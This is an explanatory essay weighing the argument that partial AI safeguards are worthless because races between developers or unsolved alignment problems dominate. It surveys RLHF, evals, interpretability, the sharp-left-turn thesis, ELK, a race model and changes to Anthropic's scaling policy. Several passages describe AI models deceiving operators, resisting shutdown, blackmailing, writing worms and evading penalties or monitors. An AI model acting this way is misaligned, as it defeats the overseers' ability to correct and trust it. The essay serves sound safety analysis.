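# The argument that partial AI safeguards are worthless because a higher-level failure dominates

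## What the argument says

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, and most of its working methods deal with one part of the danger. A test may catch a model that can help with a cyberattack, for instance, and do nothing about thieves who copy the model afterwards. People in the field often dismiss a partial safeguard of this kind because they expect something larger to override it: a harder technical problem, a race between developers, or deliberate misuse. "Interpretability does not matter," someone will say, "because a company in a race will ship the model anyway." Interpretability is research that tries to read a model's workings from its internal computations. The race is what the speaker takes to be a higher-level failure, one that lies outside the safeguard's reach and decides the outcome whether or not the safeguard works. The reasoning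 as a whole is the dominance argument. (Decision theorists use "dominance" for something else, an option that does at least as well as its rival in every case.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI with human ability or better across the board, will kill everyone. In item 26, he supposes that interpretability succeeds completely, and researchers who look inside a model still too weak to kill anyone learn that it is planning to. The result, Yudkowsky writes, is only "dying with more dignity" if DeepMind refuses to run that system and Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world two years later. He adds that knowing a medium-strength system has such plans does not tell anybody how to build a strong system without them. He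 thus gives two reasons, a race between developers and an unsolved technical problem, and disproving the first would still leave the second.

### The safeguards

Four safeguards come up often in these disputes. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model after it has learned to predict text. People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Developers use RLHF to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions or ignoring what the user asked for.

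A specification, also called a constitution, is a written statement of how a model should behave. Developers use it to produce training examples and grade the results. It should prevent behaviour that nobody chose, which results if the model picks up the unstated habits of the people who rated its answers.

Evaluations, or evals, are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an eval might test whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it lies to its operator when lying would help it finish a task. Evals are meant to keep a company from releasing, or continuing to run, a system whose dangers nobody has measured.

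Interpretability researchers try to understand how neural networks work. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, anyone with the computer can see every simulated neuron and connection, but nobody really knows how the system works, because it developed through training and no engineer designed it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has compared the research to an MRI scan, and FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* uses the same comparison. Researchers most want such a scan to catch a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing some other aim.

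### The premises

Written out, the dominance argument has three premises:

1. A higher-level failure is very likely.
2. If it happens, the safeguard does no good.
3. The safeguard does not change how likely it is.

The argument concludes that the safeguard is worthless. The one-line version about the racing company states the first premise and leaves the listener to supply most of the rest. Even if all three premises hold, a safeguard that works at all has some value in cases where the larger failure never happens, so its value is zero only if that failure is certain.

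Premise 1 is a forecast. If the predicted failure is a race, supporting evidence would include records of developers cutting tests short, or releasing a system after a bad result, when safety work conflicted with a launch date. If the predicted failure is technical, support would require repeated failed attempts at the hard problem, and some reason to think they did not fail only because of the methods people happened to try. *AGI Ruin* has a little evidence of this second kind. Yudkowsky reports that researchers at MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts being switched off and did not find one, but one institute's failure is weak evidence that nobody else could succeed.

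Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, the work of making a model do what its developers intend. If so, competition can promote safety as well as undermine it, which counts against the forecast. Rinehart's argument doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's technical worry, though, because a tool that makes today's models behave as intended may not work on a much stronger system.

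Premise 2 is about what happens inside the bad case. Supporting it directly would mean comparing the outcome there with and without the safeguard, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that has not happened, so people argue from analogy. On the website of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* with the story of OceanGate, a company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fitted its carbon-fibre submersible with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and cited these in reply to people who said the hull would fail. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring was not enough when a hull can give way in milliseconds, and the company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the instruments recorded a permanent change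 in the strain on the hull. Nobody treated this as an emergency. The submersible imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

The sensors worked but saved no one. However, eleven months passed between the reading and the implosion, and a company with a firm rule about when to stop diving could have acted on the warning in that time. OceanGate is good support for premise 2 in cases where the people who receive a warning have no theory of what it means and no plan for acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in that position today, and the strength of the analogy depends on whether they are right.

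Premise 3 is a causal claim. Supporting it requires showing that what the safeguard reveals changes nobody's conduct: the company releases on the same day, its rivals keep the same pace and governments do nothing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that every frontier lab now has a team working out what its own AI is doing, and that the companies, under very light federal regulation, decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour. A bad finding could therefore easily lead to no action. Yet the same article reports that some AI leaders call for pauses when something they see frightens them. Calling for a pause is a change in conduct even if no pause follows, which makes premise 3 harder to take for granted.

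Even in Yudkowsky's own example, the discovery changes something, since DeepMind declines to run the system and the disaster happens two years later at another company. The value of those two years depends on what people do with them. However, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that work which makes warning signs rarer may be useless or "even a bit harmful", because good control measures can keep small incidents from growing into ones that the outside world would see.

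### Three meanings of "worthless"

Someone who calls a safeguard worthless may mean that it is not enough on its own, that it is worth less than other work, or that it does harm. These claims need very different amounts of proof.

A single counterexample proves that a safeguard is not sufficient alone, and hardly anyone in the field would deny it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, says that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or internal tests. The article quotes him in support of testing models earlier. He wants to extend the safeguard to cover the gap he has found.

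Anyone who claims that a safeguard is worth less than other work should name that work and give some estimate of the value of both. A commenter on the post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* names an alternative but gives no estimates. The commenter complains of "unreasonable levels of emphasis" on interpretability and says more should go to control methods, which limit the damage a model can do even if its aims are bad.

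A claim that a safeguard does harm needs a mechanism. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) proposes that careful companies bear the cost of safety work, and investors may then prefer reckless ones. This conclusion does not follow from the three premises, and it contradicts premise 3, that a safeguard does not change how likely the larger failure is. A safeguard that helps reckless companies get ahead does change that likelihood. Anyone who claims that a safeguard does harm therefore has to drop premise 3 and make a new argument.

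In conversation, people slide from saying that a safeguard was insufficient to saying that it is a waste of money, or even dangerous, without noticing that these are different conclusions. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and urge them into impulsive actions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* recounts that OpenAI had tested the update before release and that the problem came to light only through users' reports. (Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the shortcomings of other methods.) A speaker might tell this story and conclude that evaluations are a waste of money, but it proves only that OpenAI's evaluations were insufficient. Whether the money would do more elsewhere depends on how many other faults the same tests had caught and whether the proposed substitute would have caught this one. The speaker might then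 add that evaluations are dangerous because they create false confidence. Supporting that claim would require some evidence that OpenAI would have been more careful without tests to rely on. The episode provides no evidence on either point, but a listener who has just heard a true story about a failed test is inclined to agree.

A critic can make all of these criticisms and keep them separate. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that the usual accounts of how interpretability will help are poor, that other methods would probably achieve the same goals better, and that interpretability could do harm by helping developers build more capable systems. It argues for each objection separately, so a reader can accept one and reject another. The post also calls the research "still commendable".

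### Older versions of the argument

Economists had a similar dispute in the 1960s. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana approach", which compares an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal and concludes from the gap that the arrangement is inefficient. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, his target was fellow economist Kenneth Arrow. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real arrangements with one another. He wrote that the nirvana approach is prone to the errors of believing that the grass is greener elsewhere, believing in a free lunch, and believing that people could be different (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021).

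Someone who rejects interpretability because it cannot guarantee a safe model makes the mistake Demsetz called the nirvana approach. They should compare it with releasing the same model unread, or with whatever else the researchers would have done with their time. This criticism does not apply to item 26 of *AGI Ruin*, which compares two futures that Yudkowsky thinks could really happen, one with interpretability and one without, and concludes that they end the same way. People who say that interpretability would prevent a disaster if only companies acted on its findings may well be making another mistake on Demsetz's list, which is to suppose that people could be different. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that Demsetz's own paper on property rights, published two years before his criticism of the nirvana approach, is a perfect example of it.

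The work of another economist, Albert Hirschman, comes closer to the dominance argument. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) and then in his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he sorted the standard objections to social reform since the French Revolution into three theses. The perversity thesis is that a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing that matters, because the deep structures of society will stay the same. The jeopardy thesis is that the reform may be desirable in itself but will endanger some earlier achievement.

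The dominance argument is a futility thesis in which the race, or the unsolved technical problem, takes the place of the deep structures that defeat reform. The claim that a safeguard increases the danger it was meant to reduce is a perversity thesis. The jeopardy thesis also appears in AI policy, where *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes governments that drop safeguards for fear of losing their technological lead to a rival.

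Hirschman saw that futility and perversity are hard to assert together, since a measure cannot both do nothing and make matters worse. In the lecture he says this is why different critics generally make the two arguments. But Waggish's *Albert Hirschman* describes futility as a fallback for critics whose claims of damage have failed, and reports Hirschman's remark that people switch between the theses very often.

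Putting an argument in one of these categories does not refute it. The libertarian Mises Review complained that Hirschman classified arguments instead of answering them, and that anyone who shares a proposal's aims has virtually no way to oppose it except to say that it will fail. The complaint is mostly fair, though Hirschman never held that the theses were always false. He granted that perverse effects occur, but thought that side effects much more often cancel only part of a policy's benefit. For example, compulsory seat belts may make some drivers less careful, but he thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise.

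Behavioural scientists had almost the same dispute in 2022 over "nudges", small changes such as a reminder or a new default option that steer people without forcing them. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein had argued that nudges do little about problems like obesity and draw support away from taxes and regulation. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, classed their argument as one of futility and perversity. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, answered that pointing out a failure "is not reactionary when it is true". They also describe how the economist Richard Thaler made the futility argument against large reforms in debate, saying that American politics is so broken that such reforms have no realistic chance and nudges are among the few tools left. People who call for an international halt to AI development can expect the same reply.

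Evidence about the particular measure is useful here, while neither label helps much. Sunstein's own survey of the evidence on nudges shows mixed results. Switching from opt-in to opt-out sometimes has a massive effect, and a reminder may have a modest one. Some nudges have no measurable effect, and a few make the problem worse.

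## The view that technical difficulty defeats partial methods

The technical version of the dominance argument holds that today's safety methods will stop working once AI becomes much more capable. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, set it out in his June 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects some developer to train a system whose abilities extend far beyond its training, into fields such as physics and bioengineering, until it can threaten the world more or less by itself. He does not expect its good behaviour to extend that far. In his view, a model that let its operators switch it off during training will start to resist, and will deceive them if that helps. Soares calls this change a "sharp left turn".

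His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left many descendants, and it gave them appetites for food and sex. For a long time those appetites made them act much as if they were deliberately trying to reproduce. Humans became clever enough to understand what selection had favoured, but they kept the appetites and invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

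Soares explains the difference between abilities and aims by arguing that many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic holds everywhere. A system that has begun to learn these lessons therefore tends to learn more, but nothing similar draws its aims towards what its developers want. Better reasoning may even undo earlier training, because a system that reasons well will notice that, whatever its aims, it can achieve very little after its operators switch it off.

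He illustrates the point with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in video games. The AI learns to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to leave Minecraft's landscape intact. It also answers moral questions well, and the staff decide that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities jump, and its training to accept shutdown stops working, although its training to reason well still works.

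In this version of the dominance argument, the safeguard itself fails because developers designed it for a weaker system, whereas in most other versions it works but the disaster happens in a way it doesn't cover. Premise 2, that the safeguard does no good if the larger failure happens, is almost true by definition here, because the larger failure includes the failure of the safeguard.

### Two research plans

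A month later Soares reviewed more than a dozen research plans and argued that most of them miss this problem. He wrote the review largely as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them.

Soares attributes to Owen Cotton-Barratt a plan to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask a system whether it was plotting anything and how to fix it. Soares asks what would keep the system truthful after the jump. The plan needs some reason to think truthfulness is more likely to last than other trained properties. He compares it with a task that should be easier, building a powerful AI that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, and he thinks nobody knows how to keep a very capable system aimed even at that. Truth is harder to specify because it depends on what the operators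 believe and on which omissions count as honest. He concludes that the plan assumes a solution to the problem it is supposed to help solve.

Cotton-Barratt replied that the work was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. He thought that institutions for truthful AI, if they came early enough, could leave society better placed to deal with hard problems. The work might also attract talented people who would not otherwise think about alignment, and some of what they learned might carry over. Soares's objection doesn't rule out the first benefit, because institutions built before the jump could leave people better prepared for it even if the safeguards then failed completely.

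The other plan is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded. As Soares describes it, developers would train a second system alongside the main system to report what the main system knows, including when it starts to consider deceiving them. A third system would use those reports to expose the bad behaviour, so that further training could remove it.

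Soares sees two difficulties. First, the main system's new abilities might not come from training, much as human technology accumulated in culture while human genes hardly changed. Correcting the system through training might then be too slow. Second, the reporting system might become unable to interpret the main system's thinking. He imagines neuroscientists who follow an evolving species for millions of years and learn to read its visual cortex, then find that the species has begun to reason about topology. If the reporting system does keep up, it must be very capable itself, and developers face the same problem as in the first plan because they have to keep the reporting system honest through its own jump in capability.

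Christiano replied in the comments, listing several ways a system might gain ability outside ordinary training, such as searching internally for good strategies or working out better ways to think. He wrote that some of these were real problems, but he saw none that would make the plan fail. He argued that a system that was still aligned when it discovered a risky new way of thinking would also see the risk as a problem and try to solve it. He asked Soares to describe a particular computation on which ELK would fail. In his view, researchers make progress by working on the hardest difficulty they can state concretely, even though no single difficulty covers the whole problem.

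John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that stating the problem concretely might be the hard part, in which case people who work only on what they can already state would never reach it. Christiano replied that existing plans fail for more basic reasons, so nobody has a collection of failures that only a sharp left turn would explain. Wentworth largely accepted this.

I find no way to make Soares's objection to ELK into a proof that it must fail.

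It describes ways the plan could break after a jump in abilities, and whether the plan would break depends on how the new abilities arise. But ELK was an unsolved research problem, so Christiano could not show that it would hold.

Two other researchers disputed how likely the jump is. Richard Ngo assigned Soares's view a probability of roughly 20% and thought many other possibilities were plausible. Rohin Shah called a sharp left turn unlikely and said he was trying to solve alignment for the scenarios he expected. By Ngo's estimate, a method that works only if there is no jump keeps about four fifths of its expected value.

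Soares's conclusion is milder than the dominance argument, since he claims only that partial methods are worth less than work on the core problem. He endorses work on other real problems and wants more effort to go into interpretability, which he calls a "force-multiplier" for some other plan. He also denies that alignment is extraordinarily hard, but he complains that hardly anyone works on the core problem. By his count, three approaches with MIRI's support address it, and one or two others might help if they succeeded wildly. Two more could make AI slightly safer if someone else solved the core problem, and at least nine assume the problem away or try to avoid it. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent attempts at the core problem, he would start to think the odds were good, even while doubting each attempt.

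### The 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build a superintelligence, which they define as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Their chapter on current approaches to the problem is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (*Resources for Chapter 11*, on the book's website).

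Much of their case rests on the limits of testing. Developers can safely test only systems too weak to kill everyone, but the system that matters is one strong enough to do so. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they compare this to a spacecraft that engineers have tested only on Earth and expect to survive near Mars. The same reasoning would apply to several weak methods used together, since developers could test the combination only on systems that are safe to test. A superintelligence might also look for a way to get past all the methods at once.

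In answer to the question *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call themselves fans of interpretability research and say they once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. They guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be. By comparison, they say, the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could explain every number in it. They add that even a much better understanding of AIs would be "not a full solution", because reading an AI's thoughts does not automatically give anyone the power to change them.

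People outside MIRI have also said that current methods will not last. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote for OpenAI in 2023 that RLHF depends on people supervising the AI. They argued that RLHF will not scale to superintelligence because people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Their argument does not require a sudden jump, since supervision could get worse gradually and developers might see it happening.

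### Interpretability as a test case

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a more detailed case against one partial method in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. A main target was "enumerative safety", the hope that researchers could list every feature a model represents and check for dangerous ones. Segerie argued that a feature is not dangerous by itself. A model with a feature for guns may be dangerous, or may just be good at recognising guns. Worrying abilities, such as hacking, come from many features working together. Networks also store features across overlapping groups of neurons, so checking neurons one at a time does not work, and checking every possible group would take far too much computation.

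Segerie was equally doubtful that interpretability would catch a deceptive model. He cited researcher Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels offer some means of dealing with deception, and put the field at level 2. Hubinger had also pointed out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when researchers look. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so. This is close to Soares's worry, because what researchers need to find may not exist until circumstances change.

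But unlike Soares, Segerie recommended other partial methods. He wanted researchers to try to provoke bad behaviour with carefully chosen prompts, check a model's answers for consistency, and build small deceptive models to study. If those methods also fail after a jump in ability, his comparison is of little use for judging the most dangerous systems. He may still be right about which method is more useful before then.

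Later work has supported part of Segerie's case. The features identified in language models have turned out to be less specific than they first seemed. A feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Lie detectors built from these features have generally done no better than simpler methods. Neel Nanda, whose list of reasons for interpretability Segerie attacked, now thinks the field's most ambitious aim is probably dead.

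But interpretability has had practical successes too. By December 2024, the research lab Transluce had demonstrated how to correct a small language model that ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9, a case Yudkowsky and Soares describe on the book's website. The researchers found that some of the model's most active parts were ones they had linked to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Segerie had complained that interpretability mostly explains things people already know about. This mistake was already famous, but explaining it led to a repair. Yudkowsky applauded the work and noted that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

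Christiano, who has returned to run ARC, is pursuing a much deeper kind of understanding. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he writes that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple random maths problems, but cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works. ARC wants to automate the search for explanations of how a model works and use them to predict how it will behave in new conditions. He gives the project about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Soares asked for this kind of direct work on the core problem. Christiano recommends it, but also says that many people should keep working on the existing methods.

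### Is there a clean break?

Kraus's main objection to the book is that Yudkowsky and Soares never clearly explain why they expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to kill everyone. Kraus suggests they may assume that machine intelligence will leap at some threshold, as intelligence did between chimpanzees and humans. Without such a leap, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Kraus also doubts the comparison with evolution, which had no engineers to pause it, run tests and change course.

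*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* raises another objection to the evolutionary analogy. Most people still want children, and many want their own rather than a donor's, so something like the "goal" of natural selection has survived the invention of condoms. The post then describes how alignment might proceed in small steps, so that no generation of AI has to align a system vastly smarter than itself. Developers would first train AI agents on research tasks that would take a human expert a year, where people can still check whether the agents follow instructions. They would then ask those agents to build a system that can be trusted with two-year tasks, and so on. The weaker agents could check the stronger one by pooling their work, or by giving it forecasting questions about past events and keeping the answers hidden.

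A commenter replied that the first step assumes what the plan is supposed to produce. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because human graders could not tell the difference. An AI could similarly give convincing but wrong arguments about whether a safety plan will work. The book argues similarly that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. The post's author doubts that the first system needs to be so capable, because it has to do research that people can still evaluate, and its successors would do most of the later checking.

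If the step-by-step plan is sound, a partial method that keeps one generation honest helps make the next one safe. This lowers the chance of the larger failure, so premise 3 is false. But if the first trustworthy research system must already be too capable for people to supervise, the plan cannot start.

Other reviewers criticize the kind of evidence the book offers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that it relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. They have a stake in the debate, since they report that critics say their own work will destroy the world. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in *Reason*, makes a similar complaint about thought experiments and unexamined premises. These criticisms weaken the book's claim to near-certainty, but they don't show that its prediction is false.

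### What current models can tell us

Soares anticipated the charge that nothing could prove him wrong. In the June 2022 essay, he wrote that good answers from AI systems to moral questions would be little evidence either way, because he expected systems to do better on measures of alignment right up to the jump. He admitted this was inconvenient, since sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He said his mind might be changed by a scientific understanding of intelligence, or by seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could not say in advance which levels.

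The everyday behaviour of AI models is hard to interpret. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that models are still really nice and somewhat naive, even though heavier training has made them smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of argument on their website, under *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They say that a model that truly wants to help and one with stranger drives would both be helpful in ordinary use, so people should look at unusual cases. Their examples include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailing, scheming and writing worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer).

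Such cases count against the idea that training reliably gives a model the aims its developers intended. They are not much evidence for an abrupt break, because the misbehaviour appeared before any jump, when people could still study it, whereas OpenMind had no such warning. A better test would be to train a habit into a system, such as accepting shutdown, and measure whether it persists as the system gains ability by some other means, perhaps by building up its own notes and tools. Soares's account predicts that the habit will fail as the system's abilities spread into new fields. If it persisted through several large gains, his account would look less likely.

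Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) suggests that partial methods could fail without an abrupt break. He says that modern systems are not aligned with what people intend. Developers can penalise bad behaviour, but this may produce models that still chase reward and get better at avoiding the penalty, and he thinks recent evidence has made that more likely. He sees no great conceptual difference between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government, except that the second is smarter. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. Even then, he says, they would give people time to develop another approach, though probably months or years rather than decades.

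A commenter on the post questioned whether there really are any "existing methods". It seemed to the commenter that a recent wave of cybersecurity incidents had involved all the main models at similar rates, although their developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. If that is right, the extra investment did little to prevent that kind of behaviour. Christiano had already explained in the discussion that by "break down" he meant that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He thinks developers could push their current methods much harder than they do. He considers it fairly likely that those methods could work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, and that an AI will take over anyway because developers did not apply them well enough.

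## The view that competition overrides safeguards

People who think competition decides the outcome usually start from Christiano's last worry, that developers may have workable methods and not apply them well enough. They describe three different processes and often treat them as one.

A developer that falls behind its competitors may drop a safeguard because it is expensive or takes time. The safeguard would have worked, but it is no longer in use when the danger arrives. Records of companies cutting safety measures under competitive pressure would be evidence for this view.

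Careful developers may instead keep their safeguards and lose ground. Customers, investors and staff could move to faster rivals until the safeguards protect only systems with little influence. Showing this requires evidence about which developers are gaining or losing ground, since a careful company's complaints about its rivals don't establish that it is falling behind.

Finally, one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster, even if careful companies stay ahead and keep all their safeguards. This requires a system so dangerous that a single company's mistake harms everyone. Making safeguards cheaper would help a company that is tempted to drop them, but it would not influence a company that would refuse to use them even if they were free.

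### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams would cut safety in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

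A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the model, the teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and a win for the team rather than a rival raises its expected payoff by s × e. But the team also runs a higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), and if μ is at least en, the teams choose total safety.

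With five teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team therefore takes a fifth of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%. This happens even though every team understands the risk and would rather avoid a disaster.

Knowledge changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak, because a strong team expects to win anyway. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up. It sets its safety at the gap between them divided by e, up to the maximum of 1. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

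| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more enmity between teams and usually with more teams, and the risk is always lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capability. Adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards approaches in which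 skimping on safety gives little advantage.

The model supports the claim that competitive pressure makes developers cut safeguards, but not the claim that careful developers lose. When each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team wins and is also the most careful. The model also leaves out harm from a careless straggler, because it assumes that only the winner's AI can do harm. And it describes a single race for a single prize, whereas companies that release AI systems every few months can watch one another and respond.

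### Casper's institutional case

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues more broadly that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He expects it to spread, as earlier transformative technologies did. Nuclear weapons might have let one country control the world in the 1940s, but no country managed it. He thinks it almost inevitable that, once powerful AI has spread, some leading developers will be malicious or reckless.

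Casper thinks alignment could be enough for safety only if the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if no catastrophe arose from the combined effects of many systems. Based on the history of wars and engineering disasters, he thinks people following the best safety practices of their day are very unlikely to trigger an AI catastrophe. His main example is nuclear technology, where the technical problem is virtually solved because reactors and bombs reliably do what their users want, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. He wants the field to focus on strengthening governments' abilities, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

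A commenter replied with a comparison to biology. Some laboratories study potential pandemic viruses under inadequate precautions, but inventing the strictest kind of containment was still not a waste of time. The commenter argued that one group should develop such containment and make it cheap and easy to use, while another campaigns for laboratories to use it. Casper agreed that strict containment is good, and said he had never meant that alignment solutions shouldn't exist. He complained that frontier companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies.

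That claim about priorities rests partly on a technical judgement. Casper told the commenter it was more likely than not that people are already good enough at alignment. Soares and Yudkowsky would reject this. If they are right, even the careful developers in the future Casper describes are dangerous, and better institutions would have no adequate safety practice to enforce.

Another commenter doubted that the challenge is unending. The commenter argued that systems much more capable than people could solve most coordination problems, so today's institutional difficulties might last a few decades at most. Casper replied that he thought AI was unlikely to become powerful enough to make normal institutions lose control.

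### What the companies promised

Anthropic has since made the competitive argument more sharply than Casper did, as its reason for withdrawing a promise. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes that first policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

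Anthropic ended that with a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says that the overall risk depends on all developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. The change is based on a forecast, since Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

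Anthropic gave other reasons for its earlier changes. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. Anthropic (2026) also admits to shortfalls in the policy's first year, including a set of evaluations finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help with weapons development, but dropped a promise to define tests for each level of danger before its models reached that level. Two months later it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders under one of its security standards, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that outsiders were more likely to get dangerous help by defeating a model's safeguards. Anthropic did not mention rivals in any of these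 explanations, though all three of the requirements it dropped or relaxed would burden a company in a hurry.

The 2026 policy also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outsiders must review a report on its most capable models if the public version leaves out important information. If the company justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose, it must say so and compare its safeguards with theirs. If that argument is a major part of the decision, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. In July 2026 Anthropic loosened one of the new duties, and it now guarantees the completely unredacted report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

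An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out what the company will do about competitors once it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards, and delay if it has to. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race if even one rival has weak safeguards, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a close race is the most likely case.

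The difference already matters because Anthropic stated in a November 2026 share filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic's 2025 policy required safeguards for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Under the current policy, Anthropic's own plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and tests of its models' behaviour. The policy recommends that the industry meet a much harder standard, a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal the model to cause catastrophe.

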